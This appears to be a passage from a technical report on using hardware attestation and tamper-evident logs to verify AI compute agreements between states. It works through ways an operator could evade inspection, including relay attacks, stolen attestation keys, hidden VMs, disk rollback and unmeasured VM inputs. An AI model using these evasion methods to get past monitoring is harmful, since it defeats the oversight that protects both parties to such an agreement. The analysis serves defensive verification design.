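Encrypting NVLink traffic adds overhead that software can't remove. This overhead slows training more than inference because GPUs constantly exchange intermediate results during training. Inference requests with short answers also slow down proportionally more than those with long answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt and do little work afterward.

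For the declared inference site with 10,000 GPUs, a 3% loss is equivalent to losing 300 GPUs, and a 35% loss to losing 3,500. An inspected party could reasonably refuse the larger loss but would have a harder time objecting to the smaller one. The agreement might therefore need to give the operator time to update its inference software before confidential-computing mode becomes compulsory.

These tests omit some overhead that an agreement would add. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, but an inspecting party might want it every day. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long it takes to attest or to start a confidential VM, and they tested only one server. Confidential-computing mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets network cards move data straight into and out of GPU memory, so traffic between servers has to pass through the CPU. Asad and Grunseid expect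 this to make work across servers harder but give no figure for the slowdown, which could be the largest overhead for jobs that use thousands of GPUs.

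## Attesting a whole cluster

An attestation report describes one device, but a large AI job runs on many GPUs, processors and switches. The inspecting party can hold a valid report from each of them and still not know which devices are connected or whether they are running the job in the workload record. Composite attestation binds evidence from several devices so that it describes one system. Companies can already do this for a single server, but that is not enough for a site with 10,000 GPUs.

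### Valid reports from the wrong machine

Suppose a workload record lists server 12 and its eight GPUs as the hardware that ran model M. The verifier receives one report from the server's confidential VM and eight from GPUs, all with valid signatures and a fresh nonce. The GPU reports could still come from server 40, because the nonce shows only that each device produced its report after the verifier sent the nonce. Unless the verifier compares device identities, the operator could use the GPUs in server 40 to produce reports for both servers. Nobody would then have checked the GPUs in server 12, and the operator could be training a forbidden model on them.

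The operator has the access needed to forward a challenge to another device (a relay attack) or swap a device after it has passed attestation (a substitution attack). Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker who controls the host can reassign GPUs between confidential VMs, detach and reattach them, or remove them from the server. Two NVIDIA engineers, Nertney and Gilson (2026), wrote that one of the problems they met in extending attestation to larger systems was binding separate components together to prevent relay and substitution.

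### Two ways to combine the evidence

The confidential VM can check its own GPUs and add the result to its report. In the AI service Tinfoil, as Gloria Z describes it, a small boot program runs first inside the VM, fetches attestations from the GPUs, enforces the rules in a measured configuration file, and appends the outcome to the report that the processor signs.

The inspecting party then receives one report per server, and the inspected party reveals little about its GPUs. But the inspecting party has to trust the VM. If an attacker has taken it over, or has stolen the processor's attestation key, the report can list eight GPUs as healthy when nobody checked them. The boot program also checks the GPUs against the reference values it had at startup. If NVIDIA announces a firmware flaw a month later, the inspecting party can reassess the GPUs only if the VM kept the original evidence.

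Alternatively, an outside verifier can collect all the reports and check them. Intel (2026) offers a commercial version through its Trust Authority service. A client program gathers evidence from the confidential VM and up to eight GPUs and sends it in one request. Intel checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's attestation service, and returns both results in one signed token.

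This token does not prove that the devices are in the same server, because Intel's design allows the GPU to be in a different one and the client collects the two kinds of evidence independently. NVIDIA also verifies its own GPUs, as in Cohere's service. Intel can run the GPU check locally, but it still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA.

Linked nonces would tie the evidence together more tightly. One possible scheme works as follows.

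1. The verifier sends the VM a nonce, *N*.
2. The VM asks GPU number *i* for a report with the nonce *nᵢ* = H(*N* ‖ *K* ‖ *i*), where *K* is the public half of the logging key.
3. The VM hashes the eight GPU reports together into a single value, *D*.
4. The VM requests its own report and fills the 64 bytes of free space with *N* and H(*K* ‖ *D*).
5. The verifier receives all nine reports and *K*, recalculates every value and compares.

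Reports that another VM collected contain a different *K*, so they fail in step 5. The operator could still forward the VM's requests to GPUs in another server, so the VM's software has to confirm that the GPU that signed the report is also the one at the other end of its encrypted session. Which server the GPU is in then matters little, because the VM's work goes to that GPU.

The outside verifier therefore also relies on the VM's software, but to a lesser extent. A compromised VM can misreport which GPU is doing its work, but it cannot invent a GPU or hide a GPU's firmware version. An agreement could combine the two methods by requiring the VM to start work only after its GPUs pass, and then to send the original evidence to the verifier abroad.

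### Device assignment and link encryption

Today, NVIDIA's driver inside the VM sets up the protected connection to the GPU. Newer standards for PCIe, the usual connection between a processor and its devices, give part of this job to the processor. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a confidential VM attaches and detaches a device. Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic and detects changes to it. Gu and colleagues describe the process in roughly these steps.

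1. The host starts an SPDM exchange with a trusted component inside the device.
2. A trusted component on the processor side checks the device's identity and measurements.
3. The two components set up keys, and IDE encrypts the link.
4. The confidential VM receives the evidence and makes the final decision to accept the device.
5. The device can then read and write the VM's private memory directly. A bit in each PCIe packet marks the traffic as trusted.

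TDISP also locks the device's settings before the VM accepts it. If the host changes them afterward, the device has to leave its protected state.

On Intel processors, the TDX module controls which private memory a device can reach. AMD's version uses a table of each device's security attributes. With either, a hypervisor could no longer reassign a GPU mid-job and present it as the same connection. An inspecting party would benefit most if the processor's signed report also listed the devices assigned to the VM, because it could then check the assignment without relying on the VM's software.

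Linux added its first support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, released in February 2026, and its developers plan to add more. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs still exchange data with the VM through shared memory, so an agreement that took effect now would have to work without TDISP on most existing GPU servers.

### NVLink, switches and network cards

GPUs in the same server exchange most of their data over NVLink, through chips called NVSwitches, and this traffic does not pass through the CPU. Hopper's eight-GPU mode leaves it unencrypted. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, the GPU's copy engines would have to encrypt everything before sending it, which slows some workloads, so NVIDIA changed the security model to trust NVLink instead. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical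 attack could compromise this data, but adds that equipment to decode the proprietary protocol may be hard to get. A state with its own laboratories might build that equipment.

As with traffic between the CPU and the GPU, the inspecting party should worry more about tampering than eavesdropping. Someone who changes the traffic can make the GPUs compute something other than what the VM requested. Blackwell's NVLink encryption makes this much harder. If only the GPUs hold the keys, a switch with altered firmware can drop traffic but can't read it, or change it without detection. Asad and Grunseid found that the encryption reduces bandwidth by 10 to 18 percent and makes short messages between GPUs take about four times as long.

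On Hopper the switches have to be trustworthy, so NVIDIA attests them too. NVIDIA's *Architecture*, part of the documentation for its verification tool, describes the order of the checks. The tool counts the GPUs and switches and confirms that each is in the right mode. It then attests the GPUs, attests the switches, and checks that the devices are connected in the expected configuration. It marks the GPUs as ready for work only after these checks.

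NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* shows a successful run with eight GPUs and four switches. The tool generates one nonce for all the GPUs and another for all the switches. This is enough for a customer who runs the tool inside her own VM. An inspecting party would have to supply the nonces itself and link them, especially as the tool can also load evidence from a file. It would also want its own acceptance rules, because users can't configure the tool's built-in ones.

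The tool counts only the devices it can detect. If the host attaches seven GPUs to the VM and keeps the eighth, the missing GPU will not produce a failed report, so the verifier has to know in advance that server 12 has eight GPUs.

Network cards connect servers, and some contain their own processors and operating systems. Their attestation uses much the same methods as that of GPUs. NVIDIA's attestation guide for networking equipment refers to both SPDM and DICE, and covers racks of compute trays, which include network devices, and switch trays, which run a Linux-based system. A valid report from a card identifies its firmware but doesn't show where the cable goes or what the card is sending, so the logging software has to record the connections itself.

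### Between servers and racks

A protected group of GPUs can span at most one server on Blackwell and, according to NVIDIA, one rack on Vera Rubin. Nertney and Gilson have described plans for confidential computing across several machines. The site with 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 protected groups of eight, or 139 of up to 72. In both cases, a job that spans several groups has to send data over a network the operator controls.

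NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* states that connections between applications are outside the trust boundary of its design, so applications must set up their own secure channels. For now, data traveling between GPUs in different servers has to go through both servers' processors. According to Asad and Grunseid, the direct route from GPU to network card could work inside the protected environment if the platform supported TDISP for both devices.

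The software in the VMs can record which VMs worked together on a job. Before two VMs exchange data, each checks the other's attestation report, which contains a hash of the other's public key. They then use those keys to open an encrypted channel. Each VM would write the job's name and its partners' public keys into its workload records. If server 12 lists server 13 as a partner but server 13 has no record of the job, the inspecting party knows that at least one record is wrong or missing.

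These cross-checks work only if the approved software blocks every connection it does not record. Otherwise, a VM could take part in the declared job while also exchanging data with an undeclared machine.

### A day at the site with 10,000 GPUs

With eight GPUs per host, the site has 1,250 hosts. Suppose each host runs one confidential VM and the agreement requires a report from every processor and GPU every ten minutes, or 144 times a day.

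GPU reports: 10,000 × 144 = 1,440,000 a day

CPU reports: 1,250 × 144 = 180,000 a day

If the site uses Hopper servers with four switches each, the switches add another 720,000. A modern computer system can handle the total, which comes to about two requests a second when batched by host. Each host's GPUs would just fit within Intel's limit of eight per request.

The schedule is still far more demanding than the usual single check at startup. NVIDIA has begun to offer continuous checks through Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors many GPUs and includes attestation. It depends on NVIDIA's cloud and on a program that runs on the operator's hosts, so an inspecting party could not use it unchanged.

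Even a small error rate would produce many alarms. If one GPU report in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, the inspecting party would see 1,440 failures a day. The agreement would need rules for handling the common causes of these failures.

| Event | What the verifier sees | What could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| A technician replaces a GPU | A valid report from an unlisted key, and none from the old GPU | Registration of the new GPU and an account of the old one |
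| A host restarts | A gap, then a report from a new VM with a new logging key | Advance notice, or a maintenance record |
| The operator updates firmware in stages | Two sets of measurements, one of which may fail | Approved values for both versions, and a deadline for the old one |
| A network or attestation service fails | No results from many hosts at once | A new request, and evidence that the same VMs kept running |
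| The operator diverts a host to forbidden work | A gap, as with a restart | An inspection, or evidence from another source |

Technicians would routinely replace failed GPUs. If 5 percent of the GPUs in a 10,000-GPU cluster failed in a year, technicians would replace 500, or more than one a day. The inspected party could report a working GPU as broken and move it to a hidden site, so someone has to track the removed hardware.

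When GPUs in a host run different firmware versions, one GPU can cause the whole host to fail attestation. In Intel's sample result for two GPUs, the first passes and the second fails because its versions do not match the reference values. The overall result is "false", but the token also lists the result for each GPU. The inspecting party should use these individual results so that it does not discard good evidence from seven GPUs because the eighth missed an update.

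Operators cannot always undo a firmware update. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that the company does not support returning Hopper servers from firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier. If the operator installed 1.8.0 before approval, the GPUs could keep failing attestation until the two states approved that version. The same page mentions a fault in version 1.6.0 that could make a GPU disappear from the server during startup. To a verifier, this would look the same as the operator removing the GPU.

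Outside services can cause gaps too. If NVIDIA's attestation service is slow or unavailable, Intel issues no token, and the nonce may expire before a retry succeeds. NVIDIA may also limit requests made without a customer key. The inspecting party can reduce these failures by hosting its own verifier and storing the reference values locally.

On AMD processors, matching report IDs from before and after an outage can show that the VM did not restart. The VM's software would also have to confirm that it kept the same encrypted session with each GPU throughout, because the operator could otherwise have used a GPU elsewhere and returned it. A GPU loses its session keys when it is reset, so the software should be able to detect this. These checks do not settle how to treat the resulting gaps in the log.

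### The coverage gap

Even if every report that arrives is valid and every job is properly linked, the inspecting party knows only about the VMs that responded, and none of those VMs can detect another on the same host. NVIDIA's August 2025 software release supported several confidential VMs on one server, each with its own GPU. An operator running eight such VMs could present one for attestation and not disclose the other seven.

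Some of NVIDIA's configurations are stricter. For confidential containers, which package applications inside confidential VMs, *Supported Platforms* requires the operator to put every GPU on the host into confidential-computing mode and assign them all to one VM. But a cheating operator need not keep to supported configurations, and an attestation report from one GPU does not show how the host's other GPUs are being used.

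The time needed to reach a computing threshold is

*t* = *C* / (*f* × *N* × *r*)

where *C* is the threshold, *f* is the unreported share of the site, *N* is the number of GPUs and *r* is the speed of each. At 10^15 operations per second per GPU, an unreported 1 percent of the site reaches MIRI's strict threshold of 10^24 in 116 days. The last column below assumes that training achieves 40 percent of the chips' peak speed.

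| Unreported share | GPUs | Days to 10^24 at peak speed | Days at 40% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 1,157 | 2,894 |
| 1% | 100 | 116 | 289 |
| 2% | 200 | 58 | 145 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 12 | 29 |

To keep unreported work below the threshold for a whole year, the inspecting party would have to account for all but about 31 GPUs if the unaccounted-for ones ran at peak speed, or all but 79 if they ran at the lower speed. This is a much stricter standard than most data centers need for their own monitoring.

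It also limits how many missing answers the agreement can excuse. An allowance for 2 percent of hosts to be offline covers 25 hosts with 200 GPUs. If the operator trained on those GPUs instead of repairing them, it could reach the threshold in 58 days at peak speed. The inspecting party should therefore add up the missing GPU-hours over months, as well as check that each day's total is below the limit.

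### Requiring every chip to answer

The agreement could require every GPU at the site to attest and to belong to a VM that runs the approved logging software. The verifier would keep a list of all 10,000 GPU identities. In each round, every identity would have to appear exactly once, in the evidence from one approved VM. A missing GPU would leave an identity unaccounted for, and a GPU that attested for two servers would appear twice.

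This would close most of the loophole, because a second VM would have no listed GPU left to use. It could still run on spare processor cores, but those are far slower for training. The rule works only if each GPU serves one VM at a time. NVIDIA GPUs can normally be divided among several users, but NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* lists both ways of doing this as unsupported in its confidential-computing setup. The two states would need to confirm that the GPU's firmware prevents such sharing.

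If the verifier requests reports on a fixed schedule, such as every ten minutes, the operator knows how long it has between checks. Random timing removes this advantage, and continuous records of each GPU's session would show whether the VM lost control of the GPU between reports.

A rule that every chip must attest applies only to chips on the list. If the inspected party brings in 100 undeclared GPUs, or accelerators from a maker the agreement does not cover, all 10,000 listed GPUs can pass attestation while the unlisted chips train a model. The list has to come from purchase records, physical counts or both.

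Stolen keys are a more direct threat. Suppose the inspected party has extracted the attestation keys from the processors of 13 hosts, which together have 104 GPUs. On each host it starts a confidential VM with its own training software, then signs a false report containing the approved measurement. The GPUs' reports can be genuine because they cover firmware and configuration but not the workload. The verifier receives an answer from every chip at the site and finds nothing wrong, although just over 1 percent of the GPUs are training a forbidden model. Detecting this would take evidence from outside the chips, such as power readings or a rerun of some of the declared work.

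## Tying the log to the attested software and chip

An inspecting party has to decide whether to believe a log, but an attestation report describes only hardware and software. The logging key connects the report to the log, because the hardware attests that the key belongs to the measured logging program. Companies already make this connection routinely when a VM starts. Keeping it intact through months of restarts, updates and repairs is harder, and existing prototypes don't yet handle much of that work.

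### Binding the logging key

On a server with eight GPUs, the procedure could run as follows.

1. Key pair. The measured logging program starts inside the confidential VM and generates a key pair there. The private half stays in protected memory and never goes to disk.
2. Nonce. The inspecting party's verifier sends a fresh nonce, *N*.
3. GPU evidence. The program collects a signed report and an identity certificate from each GPU.
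4. Binding. The program hashes together the public logging key *K*, the GPU evidence *G* and the log head *h* at which the new key takes over. It puts *N* and this hash in the 64 bytes of user data in the processor's report: user data = *N* ‖ H(*K* ‖ *G* ‖ *h*).
5. Hardware signature. The processor adds the launch measurement and the firmware versions, and signs the report.
6. Check. The verifier receives *K*, *G* and *h* along with the report and recalculates the hash. If it matches and the rest of the report is acceptable, the verifier registers *K* as the logging key for that server.
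7. Logging. From then on, the program signs every new log head with the private key.

Including *h* lets the verifier see whether a new key continues the old log or starts an empty one.

Commercial services already use shorter versions of step 4. Cohere generates and rotates its encryption keys inside the confidential VM and puts the public key in the report's data field. Edgeless Systems uses the field for a digest of the customer's nonce and the VM's public key. Secret Network fills it with the fingerprint of the VM's certificate and the nonce from the GPU's report, which links the two reports. These keys protect connections to a running service, but people might check a logging key's signatures years later.

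AMD's and Intel's reports both have a field for this data. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) mentions a nonce, a public key or a hash of a larger block of data as possible contents of the Intel field. According to Linux kernel documentation, the contents should include a nonce to prevent replay, but the kernel does not enforce this. A report without a nonce would still have a valid signature, so the verifier has to check for the nonce.

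GPU attestation reports are less flexible. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how the confidential VM sends a nonce to an NVIDIA Hopper GPU, which signs a report containing it. Gu and colleagues list the other contents of the H100's report and describe no field for data chosen by the VM. But the VM can choose the nonce, so it can use the linked nonces already described for clusters to tie the GPU's report to *N* and *K*. The tool in Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* uses a 32-byte nonce, which is long enough for a SHA-256 hash.

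### Three entries in a hash chain

The program calculates each log head from the previous head and the new entry:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ entryᵢ)

This works like the registers in measured boot, and the same toy function can illustrate it. The function multiplies the old value by 7, adds the number that stands for the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The value starts at zero. Suppose that entry 1 (125) records inference with model M until 08:00, entry 2 (480) records an unapproved program until 16:00, and entry 3 (233) records inference again until midnight, and that the inspected party wants to remove entry 2.

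| Version of the log | First head | Second head | Third head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 125 | 355 | 718 |
| Entry 2 changed to 481 | 125 | 356 | 725 |
| Entry 2 deleted | 125 | 108 | None |
| Entry 3 deleted | 125 | 355 | None |

If the inspecting party already holds the original third head, 718, it can detect all three changes. If it holds only the second head, 355, it can detect a change to entry 2 but not the loss of entry 3. With only the first head, 125, it can detect neither. A head protects only the entries made before it, so the inspecting party needs to receive heads often.

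The program's signature also helps, because the operator can edit the stored entries but cannot sign the false heads 356, 725 or 108. Deleting entry 3 is easier, because it leaves head 355, which the program signed at 16:00. To prevent this, the program can sign each head together with the number of entries and a recent nonce from the inspecting party. The operator then can't present the 16:00 head at midnight as the current one.

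The inspected party could send the heads abroad, keep the entries at home, and disclose an entry only when the agreement requires it. Each entry should include a random number. Otherwise, the inspecting party could guess a likely entry, such as eight hours of inference with model M, and check the guess by calculating the resulting head and comparing it with the one it received.

The amount of data is small. A site with 1,250 hosts could hash the current heads of all the hosts' logs into one 32-byte site head. Sending one every ten minutes would add up to less than 2 MB a year. To check one host's log against a site head, the inspecting party would also need the other 1,249 host heads, which total about 40 KB.

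### Restarts, updates and moves

When a VM shuts down, its private logging key disappears with its memory. The restarted program generates a new key and repeats the binding procedure. The inspecting party sees a gap, then a new key and a new report. The head in that report should be the last one the inspecting party received, or a later one that can be shown to follow from it.

A crash can erase any entries made since the last head was sent abroad. If the site sends a head every ten minutes and the operator crashes every host once a day just before a head is due, it can erase the records for 10 of every 1,440 minutes, or 0.7 percent of the site's GPU time. About half that share would be enough to reach MIRI's strict threshold within a year at peak speed. The program could avoid this by sending the head abroad and waiting for a receipt before it gives a job to the GPUs. A crash could then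 erase the record of how a job ended, but not the record that it started. However, a network failure would delay new jobs.

Honest operators also have reasons to restart. Google Cloud lists a known fault that makes GPU attestation fail with one mismatched measurement. Rebooting the VM's operating system does not clear it, but stopping and restarting the VM does. The inspecting party would see a failed GPU report followed by a new logging key, which is much the same as what it would see if the operator had tampered with the GPU and then restored it.

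After a software update, the new key comes with a new measurement, which the reference values may not yet include. The old program can prepare for this by writing the next version's measurement in a final entry and sending the resulting log head abroad before it shuts down. The new version starts from that head but should not inherit the old private key, because the inspecting party could then no longer tell which version had signed a head.

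If the operator updates the firmware of AMD's security processor while the VM is running, the logging key stays the same and signed heads continue to arrive as usual. Only a new attestation report shows the new firmware version, so the VM must re-attest periodically even if it never restarts. According to Google Cloud, the host can limit how often a VM may use the security processor, so a report might be late because the server is busy or because the operator wants to delay it.

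Replacing a GPU invalidates the GPU evidence in the old report. Kostal and colleagues assume that a VM keeps the same GPUs for its whole life and that the platform blocks attempts to plug in another. Their combined result describes the system only at the moment it produced the evidence, and any later change requires full re-attestation. Under this model, repairing one GPU would count as a restart.

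Live migration, which moves a running VM to another server, is riskier because it also copies the private logging key. The inspecting party would receive an attestation report for the same key from a second processor, with different GPUs. It could detect the move from the chip-specific key that signs AMD's report or from the platform identifier available with Intel's, but could not tell whether the original VM was still running and signing. The two states could avoid the problem by prohibiting migration. The operator would instead close the log on the old server and continue it on the new one with a new key.

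### Old disk images and second copies

Protecting a VM's memory does not guarantee that the files on its disk are current. An operator could copy the disk at noon, run a job that the program records at 14:00, then restore the noon copy and restart the VM. The program would find a log with valid hashes and signatures and continue from the noon head. This is called a rollback, and disk encryption doesn't prevent it, because the operator can restore an encrypted copy without being able to read it.

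If the inspecting party received a head at 15:00, it will notice that the restored log does not lead to that head. The same mismatch can occur innocently when a disk fails and a technician restores a backup. An honest operator who keeps a second copy of the entries elsewhere can supply the missing ones, and the inspecting party can check them against the 15:00 head. If the operator can't produce them, the agreement could treat the GPU time as unaccounted for.

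If the last signed head held abroad dates from noon, the rollback leaves no trace there. A monotonic counter, which can only go up, would help detect the rollback. The program advances the counter with every entry and includes its value in each signed head. After the rollback, the log might contain 40 entries while the counter reads 43, so the program can refuse to continue.

The counter must be stored where the operator cannot restore it along with the disk. An emulated TPM inside the VM is unsuitable if its saved state is on the same disk. Physical TPMs have such counters, but the VM would have to reach the chip through the operator's host software. AMD's and Intel's attestation reports do not include a counter that a VM can advance and that survives a restart. For now, sending log heads abroad is more practical, since rival states in an agreement already have a reason to keep each other's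 heads.

The operator could also start two VMs from one disk. Each creates its own key, obtains a valid report and continues the log from the same head. In the toy example, both copies start from 355. One adds the inference entry, 233, and reaches 718. The other adds a training job, 610, and reaches 095. Anyone who sees both heads knows that the log has split, so a cheating operator would show the inspecting party only one.

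The GPU identities in the attestation report can reveal a copy that the inspecting party never sees, whereas the heads and separate counters for the two copies cannot. This requires every listed GPU at the site to appear exactly once in the evidence, so if the hidden copy uses eight GPUs, those eight will be missing. The inspecting party also has to re-attest at unpredictable times, or the operator could attest the visible copy and then move its GPUs to the hidden one.

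If the heads go to both the rival state and an international body, the operator could send each a different branch. The two recipients would have to compare heads regularly to detect this.

### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues propose a more ambitious workload record, called a hardware-backed workload certificate. They outline design options but have not built one. The proposal assumes that secure boot keeps approved system software running on every AI chip and CPU in the cluster.

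When the operator loads a job, it declares whether the job is training or inference and where in memory the model weights and data will be. The system software then checks the declaration by examining the code or the running job. For example, chips repeatedly combine updates to the weights during training, so memory declared to hold weights should show that pattern. The software can't assume that a cluster's output is the trained model, because an operator could hide forbidden weights inside harmless-looking output.

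The software could make these checks itself, or it could sign a certificate for the logged data, which the inspecting party would later test on a cluster that both sides trust. A certificate could also list every chip in the job, which would help expose unauthorized additions.

Baker and colleagues suggest four ways to find certificates that an operator has deleted or hidden.

- Secure storage. Each chip keeps a count of its certificates, for example by permanently burning tiny fuses, and reports the count with a signature and a fresh nonce.
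- Continuous power. The chip keeps its certificates in ordinary memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. To show that the power has stayed on, the chip returns a password that the inspecting party gave it at startup.
- Compute accounting. Each certificate states how many GPU-hours the job used, and the inspecting party compares the total with what the site could have supplied.
- Offline licensing. A chip limits its own functions unless it receives confirmation that its certificates have arrived.

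Compute accounting could reveal the weekend of forbidden training in the example, which used 2,000 of the site's 10,000 GPUs. The site can supply 480,000 GPU-hours over 48 hours, but the certificates for the declared work would add up to 384,000, leaving 96,000 unexplained. This works only if the operator has claimed that the GPUs were busy or other evidence shows that they were not idle. The chips also need a clock that the operator can't falsify, and the software has to allow for chips that run faster than their rated speed.

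An operator could switch to other firmware for a weekend and then switch back. To detect this, Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that goes up on every clock cycle the chip runs without properly signed firmware. They note that the counter must be large enough not to overflow. At two billion cycles a second, a 32-bit counter would return to zero after about two seconds, while a 64-bit counter would last for nearly 300 years. The inspecting party could then see how long a chip had run unapproved firmware, though not what the chip had done in that time. This would work on existing chips only if their hardware already included such a counter, and adding one to future chips would require the manufacturer's cooperation.

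### AICert

AICert is a working prototype that produces a signed record of how someone fine-tuned a model (trained an existing model further). The startup Mithril Security and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks, released it in 2024. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* describes the procedure.

1. AICert starts a VM with a known software stack, whose measurements go into TPM registers during boot.
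2. It extends one register with a hash of its server's certificate and another with hashes of the training inputs.
3. It runs the fine-tuning and extends a third register with hashes of the outputs.
4. It requests a signed quote of all the registers and gives the user a certificate based on that quote.

AICert uses registers to hold the data that the logging scheme puts in the user-data field. Millet explains in *AICert v1.0* that the TPM's attestation key certifies the finished record. One certified record is enough to describe one training job, but a continuous log would need either a new quote for every entry or a bound key.

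*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presents AICert as a way to prove a model's origin without a trusted third party. According to Mithril Security's documentation, however, users have to trust the cloud provider, which administers the machines and supplies a virtual TPM. If the inspected party ran the data center, it would have the same control and could falsify the record. To serve an agreement, AICert would need hardware attestation that the operator can't control.

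Aguirre and Millet also list practical limits. The prototype worked only on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with publicly available data, and covered fine-tuning but not training from scratch. It did not detect poisoned data or models. No outside organization had audited it, and nobody had tested how well it resisted attack. The prototype shows that software can connect a model's hash to its declared inputs, but provides no evidence that the connection would hold if a determined operator tried to break it.

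*AIBoMGen* (2026), a later open-source platform, also generates signed records of training. It observes the training job as a neutral third party, so the record does not depend on what the developer reports. The two states in an agreement would still have to decide who runs the platform.

### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a prototype that connects a test result to a particular model. It lets an auditor test a secret model with secret questions in three stages.

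1. Preparation. A protected environment creates a key pair and attests to the public half. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model encrypted under that key. If the model is too large, the environment can compress it and publish an attestation that links the hashes of the two versions.
2. Audit. The auditor and the developer load the test and the model into a fresh environment. It runs the test and publishes an attestation that connects the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions to a single score.
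3. Use. When someone later uses the model, the environment checks that its hash matches the audited one. It returns each answer with an attestation that links the model, the score, the prompt and the answer.

The environment has no permanent disk, and the attestations go to a transparency log outside it, so there is no old disk image to restore. The hardware signs every result separately, which is simple for one audit but could become a bottleneck at a site that answers millions of requests a day. A bound logging key would let software do most of the signing.

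The researchers tested a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. They compared it with the same compressed model on ordinary processors and with an uncompressed version on a GPU. The accuracy figures come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy |
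|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Ordinary processor, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Ordinary processor, 8 cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU without an enclave | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues' figures show that their enclave run cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference. The ratio they report, 21.7, matches their ordinary four-core run instead. Most of the cost came from using a CPU. With the same number of cores, the enclave reduced speed by about 10 percent, although it needed a machine that cost twice as much per hour. They expected a version on confidential GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary inference. Asad and Grunseid later measured an overhead of a few percent on B200s with tuned software, which suggests that the overhead could be much lower.

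The prototype shows that the basic connection works, but the published protocols omit replay prevention and key rotation, which a log lasting for months would need. The researchers also do not consider attackers who only block communication. When an attestation is missing, a user can refuse the service, but an inspecting party has to consider whether the operator suppressed it.

The prototype also requires everyone to trust Amazon, which supplies the hardware and runs the cloud. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. If the two states did the same with workload records, the inspected party would have to defeat every manufacturer's protection to falsify all the copies. But one broken environment would be enough to leak the secrets the inspected party had loaded into all of them.

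## Deciding which measurements to accept

A verifier can only check a measurement by looking for it in a list of reference values, because nobody can turn a measurement back into the software that produced it. Whoever writes the list therefore decides which software an agreement accepts. The two states can write the list for the logging VM themselves. For the firmware in processors and GPUs, they mostly have to start from values that the chip maker publishes.

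### From source code to an approved hash

A compiler turns source code into the binary file that the machine runs. The measurement covers the binary, so a review of the source helps only if the reviewers can show that the binary came from it. Two people who compile the same source often get slightly different files, for instance because the compiler inserts the date or a folder name. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone who starts with the same source and tools gets exactly the same file. The two states could use a reproducible build to confirm that the binary came from the source they reviewed.

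1. Review. Engineers from both states read the source code of the logging program and of everything else in its VM, including the firmware, kernel and startup scripts.
2. Pinning. They list every outside library, compiler and build script by its hash, so that the build can't fetch a version nobody has reviewed.
3. Separate builds. Each state compiles the code on its own computers.
4. Comparison. The teams compare the hashes of their files. If these match, each team calculates the launch measurement for every permitted configuration of the VM.
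5. Joint signature. Both states sign the list of measurements, with a version number and an expiry date. The verifier ignores a list with only one signature.
6. Publication. They add the list to a hash-chained log that both keep, so neither can later claim that they approved something else.

If an attacker breaks into one state's build computers and changes the program, the hashes in step 4 will differ. But if both teams use the same tampered compiler, it would make the same change to both files, so the compiler needs a review too.

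### What the WhatsApp audit found outside the measurement

An approved hash is of little use if the VM's behavior depends on something the hash does not cover. Meta's private AI service for WhatsApp had this problem before its launch. In February 2025, six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent four weeks examining the service. They had the source code and access to working machines, and they considered attacks by Meta insiders. They found 28 problems and rated eight of them high severity (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*).

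One problem was that, after launch, the VM read environment variables from a file on a disk image that the host supplied. Programs read these variables when they start, and on Linux, the LD_PRELOAD variable makes a program load extra code. An insider could have used it to run malicious code with full privileges inside the VM without changing the measurement. Meta now allows only a fixed set of variables, with values of at most 50 characters and no unusual symbols.

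Another was the ACPI tables, which describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies them to the VM, and they can contain small programs that the kernel runs during startup. The launch measurement did not cover the tables. The auditors wrote a table for an imaginary device, started the VM with it, and confirmed that it wrote a test value to a chosen address in the VM's memory. Meta installed a new bootloader that checks the tables against an expected hash, and the launch measurement now includes that hash.

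If the logging VM had either weakness, the inspected party could alter the logging program while its attestation reports still showed the approved measurement. Before approving a measurement, the reviewers therefore need a list of every input that the VM accepts from its host. For each input, they can require the VM either to measure it, as Meta did with the ACPI tables, or to accept only harmless values, as Meta did with the variables.

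A measurement can also cover the right files and still miss a change in which one is used. Meta's hash for a folder of private files, such as model weights, covered the files' contents in alphabetical order of file name, but not the names. Suppose a folder contains an unused file X followed by the approved model Y. An insider could rename both files, keeping their order, so that the VM loads X instead, and the folder's hash would not change. Meta did not fix this, arguing that the private files cannot run code. That argument would not satisfy an inspecting party, because a record could then contain an approved hash for a model that nobody had approved.

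The VM also checked such files against a public log. When the auditors altered a file, the check reported an error, but the main service started anyway. Meta has fixed this. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) argues that similar tests with deliberately bad inputs could have caught many of the problems.

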